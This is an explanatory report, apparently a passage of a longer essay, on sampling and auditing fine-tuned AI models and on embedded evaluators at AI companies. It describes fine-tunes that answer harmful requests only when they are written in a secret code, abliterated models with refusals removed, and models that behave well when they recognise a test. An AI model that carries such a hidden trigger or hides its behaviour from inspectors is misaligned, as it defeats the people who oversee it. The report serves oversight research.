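Shavit's scheme also doesn't cover small training runs, including the fine-tuning of an existing model. Someone could use a few chips to change how a model behaves, and inspectors looking for large runs would have no reason to notice. For a large run, Shavit suggests that inspectors could test the resulting model on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Inspecting the chips would help confirm that this was the right model, but inspectors would still need tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour.

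## Fine-tuned and derived models as a population to inspect

Chip inspections look for large training runs, but most AI models come from small ones. A developer can download someone else's *base model* and alter it in a few hours on a single rented chip. The usual method is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model so that it runs on a laptop. There are too many of these *derivative models* to test one by one. An inspector could sample them, as the IRS samples tax returns, but the list of derivative models is incomplete and many of the models on it are closely related.

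### Three million public models

Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, 72% more than the 1.86 million that Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Very few of these models have many others built on them. Lambert and Brand (2026) put the number of mainline open models at about 1,500.

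Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Constellation Research quotes an earlier Hugging Face report that put growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. The count depends on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as a derivative if it starts from another model's weights, but not if it only copies the design or code, which is a sensible rule for inspectors.

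Roughly 85.6% of these models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to the technology analysts theCUBE Research. A simple random sample of 300 would therefore include about 257 little-used models and only four or five from the heavily used 1.5%.

An inspector could instead draw downloads at random, much as financial auditors draw dollars instead of invoices. The 200 most popular models took 49.6% of downloads in Hugging Face's March figures, so it would make sense to inspect all 200 and sample the rest. But downloads are a poor measure of use. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says that Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files, so automated systems can inflate the total. A company may also download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Rarely downloaded models still need some chance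 of selection, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous even if only one person uses it.

### Gaps in the register

Inspectors also need to know which models are related, but Hugging Face does not require developers to disclose this. Only 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that only 49.2% of the models in its data had a label for their main task.

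*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often a model card's text reveals the base model. A simple text search found the right base in 54.3% of 2,055 cases where the answer was already known. The test could not include developers who never disclose a base model, and there seems to be no reliable count of them. An inspector could look for undisclosed relationships between models by comparing their weights, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly.

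Many derivatives never reach Hugging Face. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reports more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in total, about twice the 151,448 then on the site. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own staff has no need to publish the result. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune some of its closed models through an online service, and only OpenAI has the full list of those fine-tuning jobs.

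Other products, like the registered apps in China, use a model's weights unchanged but add their own instructions and documents. One *agent*, a system that lets a model carry out tasks with software tools, may be able to send emails or move money, while another built on the same model can only search the web. Public authorities have no complete list of these systems either, as enforcement in New York showed.

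### Choosing what to inspect

An AI inspector has to decide what counts as one unit, whereas a tax return is a fixed document that belongs to one taxpayer. A set of weights is the easiest unit to identify, because a hash can confirm that the inspector tested the same file the developer published. However, testing the weights alone may misjudge the deployed system, because a filter may block the bad answers the test found, and weights that passed may become dangerous once an agent can use them to run code.

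Testing the deployed system comes closer to what users experience, but the result applies only to the version and settings tested, as with hiring tools. If each version counts as a separate unit, an operator that updates its system weekly creates 52 units a year. An inspector could handle this by testing whichever version is running on a randomly chosen date.

The developer is a better unit for penalties, and for checking whether anyone tests models before release. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that the developer who fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to measure and repair any loss of safety, because the loss is in the new model, not the base. But many developers are individuals identified only by a username. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022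 to 39% in 2025. A developer who faces a penalty can open a new account, much as a company owner can escape Harrington's strict group by starting a new company.

A workable compromise is to draw deployed systems or sets of weights at random and hold the developer or operator responsible for the result. This requires a law that specifies who is responsible after someone modifies a model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

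The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. For high-risk systems, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company that turns a general chatbot into a CV-sorting tool would take on the provider's duties when the high-risk rules apply.

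European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 give a different test for general-purpose models. Anyone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a base model on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and someone else fine-tunes it on 15,000 examples of 200 tokens each, going through them five times, for a total of 15 million tokens. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about 1/600,000 of the computing power used to train the base model. The rule spares small developers from paperwork meant for large ones, but computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification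 affects safety.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to safety

Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new examples are harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 7 billion parameters safety training and then fine-tuned it for ordinary tasks. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.33% to 32.33% after training on a general set of instructions and answers, and to 29.67% after training on summaries of text-message conversations. Adding safety examples to the general set reduced the score to 21.67% with one method and 3.67% with another. Developers can therefore prevent much of the damage, but testing the base model can't show whether they did.

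The effect also depends on the base model and the fine-tuning method. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot et al., 2025) covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 235 versions fine-tuned on harmless conversations and another 96 for coding. Safety fell most for Google's Gemma, stayed fairly stable for Meta's Llama and improved slightly for Qwen. Methods that add small trainable parts inside the model generally harmed safety less than methods that train only a hidden prompt in front of the user's text. LoRA, one of the less harmful methods, made up about 96% of the nearly 50,000 lightweight fine-tunes in the study's count of models on Hugging Face. Experiments that weight each method equally may therefore overstate the average loss of safety among public models.

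An inspector could use the base model and the method used to modify it as risk factors, as the FDA uses the type of drug a factory makes. The training data may be a third factor. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did far less harm than fine-tuning it on human-written answers to the same questions.

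### How much scores move by chance

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether safety tests give the same result twice. They produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and gave them 440 harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime. The harmfulness score was the share of these requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models and both sets of training data.

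The size of the increase depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, numbers that set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the same base model, data and settings produced a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Repeating the test on a single model also gave different scores, because the model's answers are partly random. The spread of these scores was generally wider after fine-tuning.

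If the legal limit were 0.78, one of those two models would pass and the other would fail, although their developers had done the same thing. The test is not necessarily wrong, because the failing model may be worse. But a developer who trains five versions and submits the best could pass without changing its methods, much as a Chinese company could draw several samples of its data and report the cleanest. An authority should test the version that people use, run the test several times and treat scores near the limit as uncertain.

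### A census of small derivatives

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones that people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started from a census of public models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four popular base models. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300, and an AI model then scored how well each was documented. The researchers read the model cards of the best-documented derivatives and chose a varied set by hand. In their main study, they used 12,538 prompts to test 14 models from two of the families, including the original versions.

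The table shows the change in safety score for the Llama models, compared with Meta's chat version. A positive number means the model became less safe.

| Model | Loss of safety, in points |
|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points, but that includes Meta's base model, which had no chat or safety training and scored 17.5 points worse. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The seven results vary so much that the true average could plausibly be zero, and the Qwen models showed no loss on average.

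A developer's stated purpose did not reliably predict the result. "Abliterated" usually means that a model's maker has deliberately removed its refusals, yet the abliterated model lost fewer points than Instruct-v2-FC. One explanation is that the original model is small and may not have refused very reliably.

These figures can't be used to estimate how many of the 2,700 derivatives are unsafe, because the researchers selected well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. With a random sample of 100 from the same census, they could have estimated the share that fail a given test to within about ten percentage points. The sample would also have included badly documented models, whose developers may be less careful.

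### Why a thousand relatives can count as 39

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 derivatives to estimate how many are unsafe. To save work, the inspector picks 20 base models at random and tests 50 derivatives of each, a method statisticians call *cluster sampling*. If derivatives of the same base model tend to pass or fail together, testing the fiftieth adds much less information than testing the first. The same problem arises when a plant inspector takes all the fruit from two cartons.

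Let *r* be the correlation between the results of two models in the same family. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always pass or fail together. When an inspector draws *n* models in families of *m*, each result overlaps with those of *m* − 1 relatives, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The sample is therefore only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

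independent models. With *n* = 1,000, *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.5, this is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. If 10% of the tested models fail, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 2 for 1,000 unrelated models.

| Correlation within a family | 1,000 models in families of 10 | 1,000 models in families of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 690 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 526 | 169 |
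| 0.5 | 182 | 39 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 is strong. If 10% of all models are unsafe, each relative of a model found to be unsafe has a 55% chance of being unsafe too. But even a correlation of 0.05 removes most of the sample's value when the families are large.

An inspector can avoid the loss of precision by drawing models individually from the whole register. A sample of 1,000 would include about 53 Qwen derivatives, roughly in proportion to their share of the register, so the estimate for the register would be as precise as the ordinary formula suggests. However, the inspector would have to prepare tests for hundreds of different base models, which takes more work per model.

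Nobody seems to have measured *r* for safety failures among public derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other, but they compared descriptions, such as licence, language and task, rather than behaviour. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. If the same were true of safety, testing one fine-tune would predict another's result better than testing the base model would. In experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, the base model made a difference, which suggests that *r* is above zero, but results varied widely among the Llama derivatives, which suggests that it is well below one.

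### Inherited and introduced flaws

Similarities between derived models make inspection easier when a flaw comes from their base model. If a base model learned during its original training to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, thousands of its derivatives may do the same, and one thorough inspection of the base could reveal the problem in all of them. Testing all 1,500 mainline models would mean inspecting only about 0.05% of the models on Hugging Face.

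The inspector would still have to check that the flaw survives fine-tuning, which can remove flaws as well as add them. Testing 30 derivatives chosen at random would give a rough answer. If all 30 have the flaw, the inspector can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at least about 90% of the family has it.

Derived models could inherit some flaws from an intermediate model rather than the original. According to Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or easily fine-tuned form. A mistake in one of its files could spread to many derived models even if the original model were sound, so inspectors should also test heavily used intermediate models.

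To find flaws that fine-tuning introduces, inspectors need a separate sample of derived models. The most useful result is the difference between each derived model and its base model on the same test. If a base model fulfils 5% of harmful requests and the derived model fulfils 30%, the fine-tuner should be held responsible for most of the problem. If both fulfil 30%, the inspector should start with the base model's developer.

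Fixing a base model doesn't fix the copies people have already made. Han and Takahashi tested a partial remedy, a small patch they calculated once from Meta's chat model and applied to its derivatives without retraining. It raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the group had lost. But each operator would have to install the patch, and the researchers don't claim it withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

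### Auditing fine-tunes with AI agents

Automation greatly reduces the human work needed to test each model. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, and giving each the 440 requests used by Fraser and colleagues would produce 88,000 answers a day. A person marking one answer a minute would need about 1,470 hours to get through them. Fraser and colleagues used an AI model to mark the answers. In its developers' tests, its agreement with human markers was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

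A fixed list of questions can miss a model that someone has trained to hide its behaviour. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate each fine-tuned model and rate its risk from 0 to 10. In one attack, the fine-tuning data taught a model to answer harmful requests only when they were written in a secret code. The agent worked out the code from the data, asked in code how to make a bomb, and decoded the model's harmful reply.

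The agent audited each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often audits of the malicious models raised an alarm, at two false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | Detected with 1% false alarms | Detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
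| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, data, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The false-alarm rate is less certain than 100 audits would suggest, because those audits covered only five harmless models. With cluster sampling like this, if *r* is 0.5, the 100 audits are worth about ten independent ones. More tools didn't always help. With no false alarms allowed, the agent detected only 6.2% of attacks using the full set of tools, but 45.3% using the set in the fourth row. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. A newer model might do better, though attackers can use newer models too.

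These results are most relevant to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, since they have the customer's data and both versions of the model. For a model on Hugging Face, an inspector may have only the weights, and the first two rows suggest that detection would then be much less reliable. The method also assumes that the original model is harmless, so it looks only for flaws that fine-tuning introduced.

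Even a good automated audit would produce many false alarms if malicious fine-tunes are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 100 of them are malicious. At the rates in the bottom row, the agent would flag about 56 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. An alarm alone would be too weak a basis for banning a customer, but the audit would reduce the number of jobs for human reviewers to examine from 100,000 to about 1,055.

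An agent that audits every job could deter attackers much more than people who audit a sample. If people audited a random 1% of jobs and caught 90% of the malicious ones they saw, an attacker would face a 0.9% chance of detection. With the agent, the chance rises to 56%, provided that human reviewers confirm the correct alarms. By Becker's test, the penalty needed to cancel the gain from an attack falls from about 111 times the gain to 1.8 times.

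However, 56% is an average over eight attacks, and an attacker would look for the kind that the agent usually misses. Egler and colleagues released their auditing agent publicly, so other researchers can improve it, but attackers can also practise against it. A company that relied on such an agent should therefore have people examine a random sample of the jobs the agent cleared, including some from customers with a clean record.

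## What an AI inspectorate could borrow and where the comparison fails

Tax offices and drug regulators manage with few inspections because they have a usable register, penalties they can impose and some idea of what their inspectors miss. An AI inspectorate would have to build most of this from scratch. The table compares the main regimes on these points. A dash means there seems to be no reliable estimate.

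| Regime | Register | Selection | Coverage | Sensitivity | Penalty | Measured deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | Everyone who files a return | Risk scores, plus a small random sample | At most a third of 1% of individual returns a year | About half of under-reported tax | 75% of the unpaid tax for fraud | Extra tax in later years of at least three times what the audit raised |
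| US food plants | About 75,000, changing constantly | Fixed intervals of three or five years | A fifth to a third a year, if on schedule | – | Recalls, enforcement action | – |
| Factories making medicines for the US | About 4,700, with some missing | Risk ranking, with a five-year limit | At most 22% a year | Unknown, but lower with advance notice | Enforcement action, goods stopped at the border | – |
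| Auditors of US-listed companies | All registered firms | Mostly by risk, partly random | Parts of 780 audits in 2025 | – | Fines, published findings | Auditors open to inspection reported more problems at clients |
| Gujarat's reformed pollution audits | 473 plants in the trial | Random auditors and random back-checks | 20% of readings checked again | – | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
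| New York hiring tools | None | Complaints and published audits | 32 companies reviewed | One of at least 17 potential problems | Up to $1,500 per violation | – |
| China's generative AI services | 1,245 filed services | All before launch, unclear afterwards | 100% before launch | – | No permission to launch | – |

### How far AI meets the same conditions

The register of AI models is better than the one New York has for hiring tools, but worse than the one the IRS has for taxpayers. Hugging Face lists more than three million models, but not those that companies keep private. An authority could fill some gaps by requiring companies that rent out chips or sell fine-tuning to report their customers' models. It would still miss developers who use their own computers.

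Choosing which models to inspect is easier. Download counts give a rough idea of how many people a fault could reach, and the base model and fine-tuning method give some indication of risk. The authority can also draw its sample by computer without outsiders knowing which models it picked.

Sensitivity is a bigger problem. The AI agent that audited fine-tuned models missed a large share of the malicious ones even when it had the training data, and nearly all of them when it could only question the model. For some risks, hardly any test exists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such risks is premature.

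Nobody seems to have measured how AI developers respond to the threat of inspection. The authority could find out by copying the Danish tax experiment. It would randomly assign developers to two groups, tell one that its chance of inspection was, say, 5% and the other 50%, then inspect all of them and compare the results.

### A budget of 1,000 inspections

Suppose a register lists 200,000 derivative models, the authority can carry out 1,000 inspections a year, and each inspection has a 60% chance of catching a violation. If the authority picks all 1,000 at random, a model has a 0.5% chance of inspection and a violator has a 0.3% chance of getting caught. By Becker's test, the penalty must exceed 333 times the gain. To deter a developer who saves $10,000 by skipping safety tests, the authority would need a fine of more than $3.3 million.

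Now suppose the inspectorate uses 900 of the inspections on the 2,000 most used models. Each of these has a 45% chance of inspection, which makes the detection probability 27%. The penalty then only has to exceed 3.7 times the gain, or about $37,000 for the same developer.

The authority chooses the other 100 models to inspect at random from the remaining 198,000. These inspections deter almost nobody, because each violator in this group has a 0.03% chance of getting caught. But if 1% of the models in the group have a particular fault, the inspections have a 45% chance of finding at least one case, which would be a sign that the rest of the register needs more attention.

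The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of catching a violator among the 2,000 | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of finding a fault present in 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 3.7 | 45% |
| Sensitivity of 0.9 | 40.5% | 2.5 | 60% |
| Sensitivity of 0.3 | 13.5% | 7.4 | 26% |
| Sensitivity of 0.06, about that of New York's reviews | 2.7% | 37 | 6% |
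| Twice as many little-used models | 27% | 3.7 | 45% |
| 500 inspections for each group | 15% | 6.7 | 95% |
| 10,000 inspections, covering all of the 2,000 and 8,000 others | 60% | 1.7 | Over 99.9% |

Apart from a much larger budget, the sensitivity of its inspections matters more than anything else the authority controls. If inspections are as weak as New York's, the necessary penalty is 37 times the gain even when the authority concentrates on the most used models. If the authority can impose fines of seven times the gain, an even split between the two groups looks attractive, because the authority would then be very likely to notice a common fault among little-used models.

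None of these plans is good at finding rare faults. If 20 of the 198,000 little-used models could help someone make a weapon, 100 random inspections would have about a 0.6% chance of finding one of them, and 8,000 would have about a 38% chance. The authority would need tips, or a cheap automated scan of the whole register, to decide where to look.

### The advantages of testing an exact copy

Food and drug inspectors have to travel to plants whose managers often know they are coming. An AI inspector can download a public model without the developer's knowledge and ask it a million questions without changing it.

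A second team can repeat an inspection of an AI model exactly, which tax examiners and restaurant inspectors generally can't do. Any difference between the two teams' findings must come from the teams, their tests or the randomness in the model's answers.

Repeating an inspection catches more faults only if the misses are partly due to chance. If each inspection has an independent 60% chance of catching a fault, three inspections have a 94% chance of catching it. But if every inspection catches the same 60% of faults, three are no better than one. Repeat inspections should therefore use different methods, and preferably different people.

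The authority could also measure its inspectors' sensitivity directly by planting faults in copies of ordinary models and counting how many the inspectors find. A food regulator could not do the same, because it would have to contaminate a factory. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the authority thought to plant, but most inspectorates have less evidence than this about how many faults they miss.

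Much of this advantage disappears when a developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own servers. The developer can then recognise the inspector's account, as companies in China can during official tests, or change the model without telling anyone. An inspector could use ordinary customer accounts, but could compare two versions of the weights only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

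### Models that change or spread after inspection

A developer can replace a model the day after it passes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For a downloadable model, a hash can show whether the file people are using is the one that passed.

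The timing of the draw matters too. If the authority inspects each of the 2,000 most used models at most once a year, a developer whose model passes in March knows it won't be inspected again that year. The authority could instead draw 75 models from the full 2,000 every month, so that a model that passed could be drawn again the next month. Some models would then be inspected more than once and fewer different models would be inspected, so the chance of catching a violation that lasts all year would fall from 27% to about 24%.

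Copying is harder to deal with because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a food company can recall lettuce. A fine may deter the next developer, but it doesn't make the released model safer. If a single failure could kill many people, a 27% chance of detection after release is far too low, and the developer could not pay for the damage. The authority should inspect every such model before release. If there were 20, they would take up only 2% of the 1,000 inspections, although each would need much more work than average.

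The authority also can't collect penalties from some developers, because they are anonymous or live outside its jurisdiction. It could require the hosting site to take the model down, but the developer might upload it again under another name. The site could use hashes to block identical files, but a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash.

### Models that behave differently under test

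Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls this evaluation awareness. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. The others are that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model.

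Inspections become less sensitive when models behave differently under test. Suppose an inspection catches 60% of violations among models that behave normally under test, but a third of the violating models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Overall sensitivity falls to 40%, so the detection probability for the most used models in the example falls from 27% to 18%. Repeating the same test would not help, because the same models would pass again. Planted faults would not reveal this loss of sensitivity either, unless the models carrying them also changed their behaviour under test.

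When factories clean up for inspectors, the usual remedy is to visit unannounced. That doesn't help if an AI model can detect when it is being tested. Records of what the model did in ordinary use are better evidence, but the developer usually holds them, so an inspector needs access to the company.

### Near-continuous oversight of the largest developers

Few companies develop the most capable models, so an authority could watch all of them closely instead of sampling, just as the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit of such a company can justify:

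- Level 1 is the best of current practice. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, so that they can rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

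Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of *frontier* systems, those no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They also want a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models. They know the work well but stand to benefit from demand for it.

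#### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see that information and share their conclusions.

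Under the new terms, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can only require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review under earlier terms, though it made no redactions.

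METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its largest assessment of Anthropic so far, estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It shows both the value and the limits of giving an outside assessor access to non-public information. Anthropic had the right to redact any such information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this evidence was missing, but readers could not check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

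METR used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four outside organisations:

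| Assessor | Subject | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Not stated |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated |

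These arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

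Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the conditions its staff will work under. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unmet. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than inspection.

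#### Voluntary access and legal requirements

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant in a comparable position would often have to withdraw. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties don't control its conclusions. But it doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

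Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The results in Gujarat suggest that how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats part of their work.

A yearly audit also suits a company's governance better than its models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of a model to go out of date fastest and audits of governance to last longest. At the interval they cite of about 110 days between major releases, an auditor who tests only the latest model once a year would examine fewer than one major release in three. Yearly audits could cover matters such as who has the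 power to stop a release, while each new model would trigger its own tests.

### Random audits inside a laboratory

Sampling is useful even for an auditor with full access to one company, because a large laboratory produces far more code and experiments than any outsider could review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to check whether the people responsible still understand the work, now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

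An auditor would select a piece of work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. The people responsible would have to explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to produce their answers. They would get too little notice to learn the material just for the meeting. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they fixed the problem.

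If the responsible staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues assume that an audit never misses a lack of understanding. If an audit detects it only 60% of the time, the numbers rise to 29 and 152. Seventeen audits are also too few to estimate how much of the work staff don't understand, since four failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 50%.

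The proposal lets auditors choose work by risk as well as at random. After reading the files, they may drop work that gives little cause for concern, unless it was selected at random. This stops them from quietly removing awkward cases from the random sample used to measure the trend.

A laboratory meets the conditions for sampling better than the public population of derivative models does. Its code repositories and experiment logs provide a fairly complete register, somebody is responsible for each piece of work, and the company can't escape the penalty of a delayed release by changing its name. However, no law requires these audits, so they depend on the company's consent. No trial has yet shown that auditors can reliably distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer.

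### Whether limited capacity favours fewer models

One deep audit, METR's assessment of Anthropic, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and included about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work on a single question at a single company. A thousand inspections of that depth would occupy roughly 600 people for a year, so the inspections in the earlier budget would have to be much lighter.

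*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes and estimates that a public body overseeing advanced AI in the US or the EU may need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors working on a single threat. Stein and colleagues call these figures rough. In aviation and nuclear security, where there are few firms and great dangers, public bodies do much of the auditing themselves. Radio devices are too numerous for that, so private firms test them and public bodies check the testers. The study did not measure which arrangement works better.

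These limits are one argument for having fewer models. An authority with 100 auditors could carry out about 170 assessments as large as METR's in a year. That would be enough to assess each of 20 advanced models eight times, but if there were 2,000 models, only one in 12 could be assessed at all. A cap on the number of models would also make it practical for public employees to do the audits, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies hire their own auditors.

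Sampling and automation can help an authority with limited capacity oversee many models. The number of inspections needed to find a common fault hardly depends on how many models there are, and an AI agent can scan thousands of models that no person will read about. These methods work well for common faults that a standard test can detect, but they are weaker for deterrence, which depends on coverage, and for risks that only experts with access to the company can assess.

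With risk-based selection, most additional models also have little effect on how closely the high-risk ones are inspected. In the example budget, doubling the number of little-used models left the detection probability for the 2,000 most used ones at 27%. Each highly capable or widely used model would get less scrutiny only if the number of such models grew. At most, that supports limiting or licensing those models, not the hundreds of thousands of small derivatives. A general cap would also be hard to enforce against people who already have the weights, and it might push them off the public register.

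A further objection is that when people depend on fewer models, a flaw in one of them reaches more people. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that auditors miss. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that a flaw affects everyone at once. If people are spread evenly over 20 unrelated models, a flaw in one affects only a twentieth of users, and it is almost impossible for all 20 to be flawed. But the chance that at least one is flawed is 64%.

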